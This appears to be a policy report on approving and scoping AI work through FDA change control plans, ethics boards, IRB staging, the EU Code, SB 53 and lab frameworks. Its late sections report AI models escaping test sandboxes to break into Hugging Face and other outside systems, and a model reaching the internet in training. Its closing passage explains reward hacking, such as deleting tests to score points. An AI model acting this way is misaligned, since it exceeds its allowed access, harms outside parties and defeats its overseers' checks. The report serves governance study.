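The FDA first used software it had already reviewed to test whether a summary of a company's appraisal could replace some of the usual documents. Reviewers could work with a detailed report, or with a short statement that the company was precertified if they did not have to examine the appraisal further. A summary of intermediate length worked worst because it raised more questions than it answered, particularly for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal.

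The agency then tried the method on new products. Volunteer companies applied through the De Novo route, which is for low- and moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. FDA staff carried out the normal review and compared it with a "mock" package, which combined the appraisal of the company with a shortened review of the product. The mock package did not affect whether the company could sell the device, so the FDA could test the new method without exposing patients to its mistakes.

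An AI company could run the same kind of trial. Before giving a team a standing approval, it could keep reviewing every job for a month and record which jobs the approval would have let through. If the review stopped a job that the approval would have allowed, that would suggest the approval's scope was too broad.

The FDA's trial produced little evidence of this kind because it had few suitable devices. The first appraisals also had no preset criteria, and their results were too vague to support decisions about products. The trial compared packages of evidence, so it could not show whether patients were safer using software from the companies with the best appraisals.

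#### Why the FDA wanted a new law

During the pilot, at least one medical technology group argued that the FDA needed Congress's approval to launch the full programme, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program*. In its final report, the FDA largely agreed, saying the approach was impractical under existing law.

The FDA could not make participants supply more information than the law already required. They volunteered a good deal, but in such different forms that it was hard to compare. The De Novo route caused another problem. When the FDA approves a new type of device this way, it sets conditions, called special controls, that apply to every later device that is substantially equivalent. Conditions written for an appraised company would therefore also have applied to competitors' equivalent devices, even if the FDA had never appraised the competitors themselves.

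New legal powers could remove these obstacles, but they would not solve another problem the pilot found. A company appraisal could not replace reviews of a product's own clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and these reviews were especially valuable for high-risk and novel devices. The FDA could not yet even identify which low-risk devices needed only an appraisal. A company with excellent testing habits can still produce software that misreads scans from one group of patients, and finding that error requires testing the software on scans from that group.

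The FDA still saw a use for company appraisals. They could cover matters common to all of a company's products, such as how it tracks defects, and leave reviewers more time for clinical results and security. This would shorten each review without assuming that a product is good because the company is.

### Approving a list of changes instead

In December 2022, three months after the FDA ended the pilot, Congress gave it explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans, which are much narrower in scope. In such a plan, a manufacturer first applying to sell a device describes the changes it plans to make later. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that if the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

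The current guidance for devices that use AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), published that August. It recommends the same three parts as the FDA's 2024 edition, which it replaced and which describes them at length:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change and the performance it expects. It also says whether people or software will make the change, and whether every copy of the device will get it.
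- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

The 2024 edition advises manufacturers to propose only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Changing the plan itself generally requires another application, so a manufacturer cannot widen its approved scope on its own.

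#### Retraining a patient monitor

One of the FDA's invented examples is software for intensive care. It analyses signals such as a patient's heartbeat, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Its plan requires a significant reduction in false alarms and a sensitivity (the share of real emergencies detected) within a set margin of the original version's.

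The manufacturer collects the data, retrains the model and runs the tests in the protocol. Once the new version passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and records the change. It does not need to submit a new application.

Comparing each new version with the original device keeps small losses from adding up in anything the manufacturer measures. Suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. Leaving aside sampling error, every later version must detect at least 88%. If the plan compared each version only with the one before it, five updates could each lose two points and pass, and the monitor would end up detecting 80%. Nuclear operators face this kind of scope drift because they judge each change against the plant as it currently stands.

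In another version of the example, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. To add this to the device's stated uses, the manufacturer must submit a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Even a planned change can require a new application if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In an example about ventilator settings, the manufacturer retrains the model as planned but has to check it against a different reference standard from the protocol's, so it must apply again.

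If a manufacturer ignores its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek its seizure or a court order. But the agency may not see each update before patients are exposed to it. The manufacturer runs the tests and keeps the results, so the plan depends on honest records and competent staff. For devices that need the FDA's strictest form of approval, the agency must refuse a plan if the company's manufacturing controls break the rules.

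Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices were not using these plans, according to RAPS's report on a JAMA Health Forum research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, which looked at devices from 2023 to 2025. The researchers called this a missed opportunity to improve the devices. Low use also means there is little experience of how well the plans work over many updates. The FDA nevertheless intends to extend its advice beyond AI, and its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general.

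### A good company or a bounded list

An inspector can check a company's work against a bounded list, but approving a company for its general quality relies on a prediction about how it will behave. If the FAA's approval of MCAS had explicitly covered high-speed use with a limit of 0.6 degrees, the 2.5-degree version would have been outside it. Boeing could still have failed to report the change, but an inspector could have found the breach by comparing the software with the approval, without having to judge Boeing's culture.

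The list has the opposite weakness, since it covers only what someone thought to write down. An appraisal can reveal that a company ignores complaints or releases updates without testing them properly, even if nobody foresaw the fault that results. Appraisals are therefore useful evidence for deciding how often to inspect a company, and they are relevant to proposals to regulate AI developers as entities. They are much weaker evidence for letting a particular dangerous experiment proceed.

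Some AI work would suit a change control plan. Suppose the machine learning team retrains a customer-service model every month on new conversations. A reviewer could approve a year of retraining with data from the same source, provided each version's score on a set of hacking tasks stays within two points of the original model's. The team would test each version before using it and stop if a version failed. Twelve training runs would need one approval, and small increases in hacking ability on those tasks could not accumulate unnoticed.

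Exploratory research fits much less well. The FDA asks for specific changes with tests chosen in advance, while a researcher trying a new training method may not know what will change. The patient monitor's manufacturer had to apply again because it wanted to offer predictions as a new use. But an AI model that has learned to break into computers is dangerous even if no one plans to offer that ability, so the protocol for an AI experiment would also have to include tests for dangerous abilities that the researchers were not trying to produce.

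## Ethics boards that review an AI project once

The FDA can ask for tests chosen in advance because the manufacturer already has a device, but a university that funds AI research usually has only a proposal. Since 2020, Stanford has put some of these proposals through its Ethics and Society Review (ESR). Before the researchers receive any money, a panel considers how their project might harm society. The panel normally reviews each project once, and its approval covers every experiment that the grant pays for.

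### From statement to grant

The ESR's main partner is Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which awards research grants within the university. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) write in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that they tied the review to funding because researchers often needed money, while most AI research at Stanford went ahead without an IRB's review.

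Applicants write a two-part statement of about a page. They first describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and the design decisions that put the principles into practice. The ESR added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

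Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) judges the proposals on merit and sends the ethics panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each proposal, including one from outside the project's field. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, though researchers see only the comments. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying projects and decides which researchers must reply before it will recommend the grant. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange takes one to two weeks, and researchers put their replies and commitments in writing. The panel can recommend against a grant, but HAI makes the final decision.

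One team wanted to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, whose data the team would use, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present and to test the system with diverse groups of students. It said that answering the last question was one of the project's aims, and promised to consult experts on educational equity. An auditor could later check the first two promises, but the third let the team leave an important design choice until after the review.

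### The first 41 proposals

In its first year the ESR reviewed six large grants and 35 smaller seed grants. The panel required a reply from all six large projects and from ten of the seed projects, three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several. This record cannot show whether the panel would stop a dangerous project, because a panel that never refuses may be good at improving projects or too lenient.

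Bernstein and colleagues counted the concerns that came up in the 35 seed proposals. The panel's figures include only concerns the researchers had not raised themselves.

| Concern | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in the design | 13 | 8 |
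| Misuse | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel added at least one concern to 26 of the 35 proposals, including 18 of the 25 that it passed without requiring a reply. Its outside reviewers evidently noticed risks that the researchers had missed or left out. The second row shows some duplication with IRBs, and one engineer complained that the process felt like another IRB review.

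The researchers mostly liked the ESR. All 26 who answered a survey were willing to go through it again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for the 58% runs from 37% to 77%. In interviews, though, only four of 16 researchers could name a specific change they had made, although six others expected an effect later. One of the four considered reorganising the whole project around privacy. Another interviewee might have made changes, but the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

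These answers are weak evidence that the ESR reduced harm. The survey went only to seed-grant researchers, and those from 12 of the 35 projects did not respond. Nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. Of the respondents, 73% agreed that the ESR had made public criticism of their project less likely, but a project can avoid criticism and still do harm.

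Stanford HAI (2024) later told the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, that the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. HAI described the panel's role as coaching, which fits researchers' requests for more guidance in the first-year interviews. The new figures still show how often people discussed risks, not whether those discussions prevented harm.

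### After the money arrives

Reviewing at the funding stage has advantages. It takes one review per project and reaches every applicant, including those who would never volunteer for an ethics discussion. It also comes while the design is still easy to change. The prospect of review can help even before the review begins. One engineer said the team had spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its own technology because it expected questions from the panel.

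An AI company could do something similar when it allocates computing time. The machine learning team would write one statement each quarter, and a panel would discuss it before the team received its allocation. But the statement might describe training a model to repair software, and in the seventh week a researcher might decide to give the model web access. The panel would have approved the project without considering the risks of web access, and the team would already have its computing time.

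Bernstein and colleagues saw this weakness. They planned to re-examine projects each year through researchers' grant reports, and in 2021 they were arranging for HAI to request an update on anything that affected the original statement. The ESR continues, and Stanford HAI's call for proposals, *2026 Seed Grants*, still requires a one-page statement. But the grants last one year, and the only report the call requires is due 30 days after the project ends and covers findings, impact, future plans and publications. The call does not require researchers to return to the panel if the project changes, and an annual check would come too late for a one-year project.

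An earlier report could fill the gap. Stanford HAI's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics*, which covers a separate programme, requires a brief interim report after six months. Adding a question about new risks would take very little work.

At least one team returned to the ESR although no rule required it to. The team was developing software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel encouraged stronger safeguards. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, the researchers decided that the existing guidance was inadequate and asked the ESR for more help. This is encouraging, but a change trigger is mainly for researchers who would not return voluntarily.

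### Jordan's committee

A different approach is to sort projects by risk before deciding how much review they need. In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, Jordan (2019) proposed a committee modelled mainly on institutional biosafety committees, adapting their risk groups and the NIH's tiers of review.

She sorts AI systems into four risk groups by how far they might interfere with people's decisions or welfare and how easily someone could correct the damage. A game that adapts to its player belongs in group 1. Diagnostic software that might erode doctors' own skills belongs in group 2, and a superintelligent system that could copy itself beyond human control belongs in group 4. Exempt work would include classroom demonstrations on machines with no network connection. Researchers would notify the committee before starting other low-risk work, and would need its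 approval for early tests of riskier systems. The most dangerous projects would also go to a federal committee.

The level of review depends partly on the setting. Testing an adaptive algorithm with volunteers in a controlled laboratory would need less review than releasing a self-correcting system onto a loosely controlled network. Moving a project from the first setting to the second would therefore be an obvious reason for further review. Jordan expected the committee's staff to track amendments, but did not specify which changes would require an amendment.

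Some of her categories would be risky to adopt now. She exempted buying commercial AI systems to study their characteristics. Read literally, that could cover an experiment testing how well a commercial model attacks other computers, although she also wanted separate review of research with military or surveillance uses. A list of risk groups therefore needs regular revision.

Jordan warned that committees can become slow and expensive, that powerful interests can capture them, and that frustrated researchers may deliberately ignore them. She added that a committee without enough resources or enforcement powers would achieve little.

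### One cancer project, three reviews

*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes bringing a project back for review as it gets closer to affecting people. Researchers first write down what the system should do, for whom and in what setting, and which decisions must not be based on its output, which amounts to an approved scope for the system. The IRB then reviews the project in three stages.

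One of their examples is a study that combines clinical, genetic and imaging data to improve rectal cancer treatment. Suppose the team wants a model that predicts which tumours will shrink after radiotherapy.

In the first stage, training, the team develops the model using past patients' records. The IRB checks where the data came from, whether they represent the patients the model is for, and whether the scientific design is sound. The team may say it hopes to help future patients, but the approval covers only work on existing records. Within that limit, the team can train and compare many versions. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, which recommends the same three stages, notes that studies using records without identifying details generally qualify for exemption or a lighter review.

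**Stage 2: testing.** Once the model has found a useful pattern, the team submits a modification, and the IRB reviews the project again. Surgeons may now see and rate the predictions, but nobody may use them to treat a patient or enter them in medical records. The IRB looks at the plans for measuring accuracy, comparing results across demographic groups and testing the model with ambiguous or misleading inputs. It also decides whether the software is a medical device.

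**Stage 3: real use.** Doctors begin to use the predictions when choosing treatments, so the project needs a third review. The IRB checks that doctors can overrule the model and that patients generally know it is involved. It also requires a plan for switching the model off when the study ends and a monitoring plan that specifies what results would lead to changes or suspension.

Further review may follow. If the team retrains the model on data from new patients during Stage 3, someone must decide whether the change is important enough to need another approval. The project can also return to an earlier stage.

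The number of reviews therefore depends on how the team uses the model, not on how many versions it trains. The framework also covers decisions that the ESR would miss because researchers make them after receiving the grant.

More than 21 institutions have adopted or adapted the framework, according to Eto and colleagues, who presented it at more than 28 institutions and conferences. Their evidence that it helps is mostly favourable comments and reports that reviewers felt more confident. They criticise an earlier US Department of Veterans Affairs trial of AI questions for IRBs because it measured reviewers' attitudes without showing that the questions changed decisions or protected participants better. The same criticism applies to their own framework. They also give no figures for how much time it saves.

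The framework assumes that a model in training cannot yet affect anyone's treatment or opportunities. This is reasonable for the cancer model, which only produces predictions that nobody acts on. The assumption is unsafe for a model that can run code and reach other machines during training, as OpenAI's DNS flaw in September 2026 showed. The machine learning team's job on finding security holes has no patients or users, so it would look like Stage 1 work and get the lightest review. For such jobs, the stages would have to depend on what the model can do and reach during training, as well as who will eventually use it.

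### Facts for a short check

Staged review works only if someone notices that a project has reached the next stage. Emory University's IRB has a form that collects many of the relevant facts. Huang (2026), in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, describes the form from the point of view of an AI expert who reviews studies there, and does not present the account as official policy. Study teams answer questions such as these:

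- Does the model keep learning during the study, or does it stay fixed?
- Will anyone keep the trained model afterwards?
- Does the training use identifiable health information?
- Who will see the outputs about individual participants?
- Could the AI affect anyone's eligibility, safety or care?

Most of these questions are easier to answer and audit than a general question about harm to society. They also help the IRB decide when it needs specialist advice. A study that uses a fixed model to mark brain tumours on old scans needs no separate AI review. If a study uses a chatbot to give participants unscripted advice about a cancer diagnosis, the IRB probably needs advice from an AI expert, but the expert does not make the decision.

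The answers can also be used to trigger another review when a project changes. If a team writes that its model will stay fixed and later lets it learn from participants, an auditor can compare the form with the software. Huang tells teams to separate current work from future work that would need an amendment or a new application.

Researchers have to answer some questions before training starts. If a patient withdraws from a study after a language model has been trained on her medical notes, the hospital can delete the notes, but removing their influence from the model might require retraining it. Huang advises researchers to explain this limit in the consent form and to promise retraining only if they can do it.

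## Safety frameworks and model reports in AI law

A university's IRB reviews an AI project before it starts, while the laws on the largest AI developers mostly apply later, when a company releases a model. The European Union and California require a developer to write one document about how the whole company manages severe risks, and a separate report on each important model. The developer sends some of these documents to regulators and publishes others, but neither set of rules requires it to wait for outside approval.

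### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them one way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also from the Commission, listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

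*European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), gives the timetable for the underlying rules. The rules applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office could enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. On that timetable, enforcement against new models began only about two months ago.

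A signatory first writes a company-wide Safety and Security Framework. The Framework defines risk tiers by what a model can do and describes the safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must lie beyond the company's current model, and the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The company must approve the Framework internally at least two weeks before releasing the model, and then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

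The company reassesses its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework no longer works or that staff are not following it. A serious incident or a change in how the company develops models could be such a reason. The assessment covers the models the company expects to build over the next year and any breaches since the last assessment. A US hospital does not assess its planned work or past breaches when it renews its Federalwide Assurance.

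Each covered model also needs a Model Report by the time it goes on the market. The company must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must also supply the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late if the company provides an interim version straight away.

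The conditions in the report are change triggers that the company writes for itself. The Code adds others:

- Further training, new tools or more computing power while answering materially changes what the model can do.
- People start to use the model in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, is involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Better testing methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

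If any of these seriously undermines the case for accepting the risks, the company must update the report. If the cause is a deliberate change that the company plans to release, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before the release. The company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

These triggers would cover several changes that caused trouble in other fields, such as a new tool or a stronger version of an approved system. But the company decides whether a change is material and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives the report and can question it, but the company does not need the Office's approval to release the model.

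### Models similar to one already assessed

The Code allows a lighter assessment for "similarly safe or safer" models, because a full one would be wasteful for a smaller, cheaper version of a model the company had already tested. The company compares the new model with a safe reference model for each risk separately, so a model might qualify for the lighter assessment on biological weapons but not on hacking.

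The reference must have gone through a full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its report. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve. The company must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the company built it, and must have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

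1. The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. On quick but up-to-date benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin. The company may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

If a model qualifies, the company does not have to use independent evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to keep testing the model after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. It does not have to publish a summary of the report on a qualifying model, but it still has to write the report and justify the comparison there. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do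 the work it skipped.

Accepting models from before July 2025 without a full assessment is a minor worry, because AI has moved so fast that a model no more capable than those is now well behind the frontier. Scope drift is more serious. The Code leaves unclear whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small gains in hacking skill could add up over several releases. AI companies should prevent this by always using the last fully assessed model as the reference, as the manufacturer does with its device in the FDA's patient monitor example.

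With that fix, the idea would work well for the machine learning team. A reviewer could examine one model in one sandbox with one set of tools, then let the team run any job whose saved copies never score higher than that model in the same setting.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, the same threshold as in the vetoed SB 1047. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun training such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

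A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover when the developer considers a model dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside testers and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The state does not approve the original framework or the change.

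A developer publishes a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role outside evaluators played. Each company explains in its framework how it decides what counts as "substantially modified", so it largely determines which changes require a new report.

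A company that violates its own published framework also violates the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general would have to seek in court. That is a small sum for companies of this size, although a public lawsuit could harm them more in other ways. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that SB 53 omits two stricter parts of SB 1047: safety procedures before training and yearly third-party audits.

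The law's future depends partly on the federal government. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), the president sought to pre-empt state AI laws with an order in December 2025. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes two federal proposals from June 2026: a blueprint from OpenAI and a bipartisan draft bill. Neither had replaced the state laws by August, when the advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with statutes on frontier safety frameworks.

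ARI also claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases without specifying its criteria. If so, US developers do face case-by-case approval, but without a written scope or standard that they or the public could check.

### OpenAI's single document for both

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. It is both the framework that SB 53 requires and a public summary of the fuller framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office. OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond what the law requires.

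OpenAI promises to reassess the new framework at least every 12 months. Material updates go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for complying with the EU Code. For each covered model, OpenAI sorts the risks of hacking, weapons and loss of control into three tiers. It releases the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule out that it has.

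Some of OpenAI's promises are looser than the Code's:

| | EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Quick tests at trigger points | The company will run them throughout the model's life | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
| Six-monthly check on the most capable models | An updated report, unless an exception applies | A decision on whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed | Capabilities have not "materially" changed |

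The difference in the last row could matter if, for example, OpenAI gives a model web access and its test scores stay the same. Under the Code's wording, the exception would not apply because the model has a new tool. OpenAI's wording mentions only capabilities, so the company could argue that the exception applies, although a new tool might require an update under another clause. These differences may be harmless, since the fuller document that the AI Office holds may follow the Code exactly, but outsiders can check only the public document.

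OpenAI's framework covers models it has released and, "in some cases", models it uses only internally. For internal models, it covers the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. Most research jobs therefore fall under OpenAI's other policies, including the safety review before a model moves from research to employee use.

### Three events and the records they leave

Suppose the machine learning team belongs to a large developer that has signed the Code and sells its models in Europe and California. It first releases a new frontier model, then sells a fine-tuned variant. Later it trains a third model, which is never released, to find security holes.

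| Event | EU Code | SB 53 | New record outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | Full assessment and Model Report | Transparency report | Yes: a detailed filing and a public report |
| Fine-tuned variant for sale | Assessment and updated report first, if the change undermines the case for accepting the risks | New report if the company considers the variant substantially modified | Only if the company judges the change large enough |
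| Internal experiment | Quick tests at trigger points, but no Model Report | Possibly part of a confidential summary | Usually none about the experiment itself |

The Code generally treats fine-tuned versions as parts of one model, so the team would update the existing report to cover the variant instead of starting another. Whether it should also reassess the model depends on what it changed. If it had taught the model to answer customers politely, it could reasonably decide that the case for accepting the risks still held, and outsiders might learn nothing about the variant's safety until a later report. If it had made the model much better at repairing software, the model's hacking skills might have improved too, and the team should reassess it before selling it.

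The internal experiment is in some respects the most dangerous of the three, yet the least has to be reported about it. During development, the Code requires signatories to run quick tests at points they have chosen, such as when a model gets a new tool, and to continue only if they find the risks acceptable. But they must send the AI Office a Model Report only when they put a model on the market. Until then, the company keeps the test results to itself unless the AI Office asks for them. A report on another model must describe the company's development plans for the next six months, which might give some indication of the experiment.

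SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. A developer running 200 jobs a month would run 600 between three-monthly summaries and would not have to list them.

SB 53 also does not define "internal use". Its definition of catastrophic risk lists development, storage, use and deployment separately, so a company could argue that a training run is development rather than use and leave it out of the summary. Lending the model to an outside laboratory would not necessarily trigger a public report either, because sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it.

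An accident would produce a record only if it was serious enough. California requires a report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Deception by a model can also count if it happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. A flaw like OpenAI's in September 2026, which gave a model in training limited internet access, would probably not qualify if nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one. The EU Code covers more such cases, because signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. A near miss may also lead a signatory to update a model's report, but only if the model has been released, because unreleased models don't have one.

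### Anthropic's reports by the calendar

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and requires the company to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has also signed the EU Code and falls under SB 53, so these reports are in addition to its legal duties.

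A report on a fixed schedule is harder to avoid because it is due whether or not a fine-tuned model counts as "substantially modified". One report can also cover several models together, which matters if the company uses one of them to train or test another. If internal models are within its scope, the report can cover them long before a release would bring them to outsiders' attention.

Scheduled reports leave gaps. The machine learning team could start a six-week experiment after one report and delete the model before the next. Even a complete report would describe that risk only after the team had taken it. Scheduled reports therefore work best when combined with reports triggered by changes, as in the EU Code's rules for a company's most capable models.

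External reviews would make the reports more useful. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, the power to request an external review of a Risk Report. The trust also approves the company's choice of reviewers. Such a review is more independent than an internal check, but it does not give permission to run an experiment.

Anthropic's policy changes quickly. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, so the company had revised the policy four times in less than five months. Some revisions, such as the trust's new powers, tightened it, but Anthropic can also loosen it. GovAI notes that Anthropic describes the goals in the accompanying safety roadmap as "no hard commitments". The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that flexibility is the policy's main design principle and that dropping the previous version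 broke promises people had relied on.

Anthropic can fairly reply that its earlier policy changed behaviour. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. Voluntary documents can spread good practice, but they protect poorly when following them becomes expensive.

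### Regulating the company or approving the model

Records that begin at release support Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating large developers. Most of the debate they describe is about whether the law should focus on AI models or their uses. An experiment that stays inside the company has no customers and may produce no model that the company keeps, but a law that covers the company can still apply to it.

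Computing thresholds are also becoming a less reliable way to identify dangerous models. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could once roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources used in its initial training. He sees growing evidence that this is ceasing to be true, which would weaken rules that rely on such predictions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) adds that developers could game a threshold if the count left out repeated calculations and abandoned branches of training. A test based on a company's size avoids both problems. SB 53 avoids them only partly, because its revenue test applies only to companies that have also passed the computing threshold.

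The main objection is that regulators can end up just checking a company's paperwork. ARI complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company rewrite it. The FDA generally does not let a device manufacturer widen its own change plan this way.

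Supporters of entity-based rules can answer that this is a fault in current laws, and that a better law could set minimum standards and require on-site inspections. A proposal in Lawfare would create a self-regulatory organisation whose rules bind every frontier developer with the force of law. A government supervisor, and then the federal courts, would hear appeals. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body. The body's governance and its relationship with the supervisor are meant to prevent this. Nobody has yet tried this kind of organisation in AI. Its rules could cover research as well as releases, so inspectors could ask for the records of a job on finding security holes.

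Others want a regulator to approve each advanced model, as the FDA does with new drugs. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to block the next step. A company has to test well to get permission, and if it expects to need permission again, it has a reason to behave well in the meantime. A company that only has to file or publish a framework has much less reason to do either.

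Approval also depends on conditions that are easy to overlook in medicine:

| What approval needs | In medicine | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A particular molecule or device | Fine-tuning or new software around a model can change its risks |
| Known companies | Drug developers register and seek patents | A few large developers are well known, but smaller ones and firms that adapt models may not be |
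| Tests that measure the risk | Doctors know to look for liver damage and can estimate its frequency | Some harms may be new, with no record from which to estimate probabilities |
| Visible testing and development | Regulators know about trials and can usually detect illegal sales | Developers can keep tests private, though large training runs need a lot of computing power |

Carpenter and Ezell think the gaps in testing and enforcement are the most serious. Bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis missed the danger because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI safety tests could similarly miss a harm that nobody had imagined, and a model might behave better during a test than in use. Someone also has to enforce testing requirements. Companies owed the FDA 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008 but had completed only 26 of them five years later.

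Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Drug regulation began in 1906 with the power to remove products from the market, and developed over decades as testing improved. AI rules could develop in the same way, starting with reports and incident records from which regulators learn what to measure. The EU Code already partly defines what counts as a version of a model and when two models are similar. However, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, the first severe AI accident might be irreversible, so regulators cannot safely wait for that kind of harm to happen before learning about it.

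Their doubts apply less strongly to a single dangerous experiment than to a whole frontier model. A reviewer who has to predict everything a released model will do for millions of users has little evidence to work from. But someone reviewing the job on finding security holes can examine the starting model, the tools and the sandbox, and can require tests of the sandbox before the job starts. The company could present that evidence in a safety case for the run. The possible harms would still be uncertain, but there would be fewer to consider, and stopping the job would not take a product away from anyone.

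## Training environments and training runs at two AI laboratories in 2026

Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 requires developers to get outside approval for individual experiments, so the checks on risky ones depend mostly on the company's own rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their rules in 2026 after accidents in testing and training. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, in July, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its records and found four incidents, the earliest from January, in which its models had broken into outside organisations' computers during similar tests. In September, an OpenAI model in training also reached the internet.

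Nearly everything known about the new rules comes from the two companies, which have an interest in making their own fixes sound thorough.

### Anthropic's freeze on training environments

A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a task setting with a scoring rule, in which a company trains a model. For example, an environment might give the model a broken program and award a point if the repaired version passes some tests. If the model can also earn the point by deleting the tests, training may teach it to cheat, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking.

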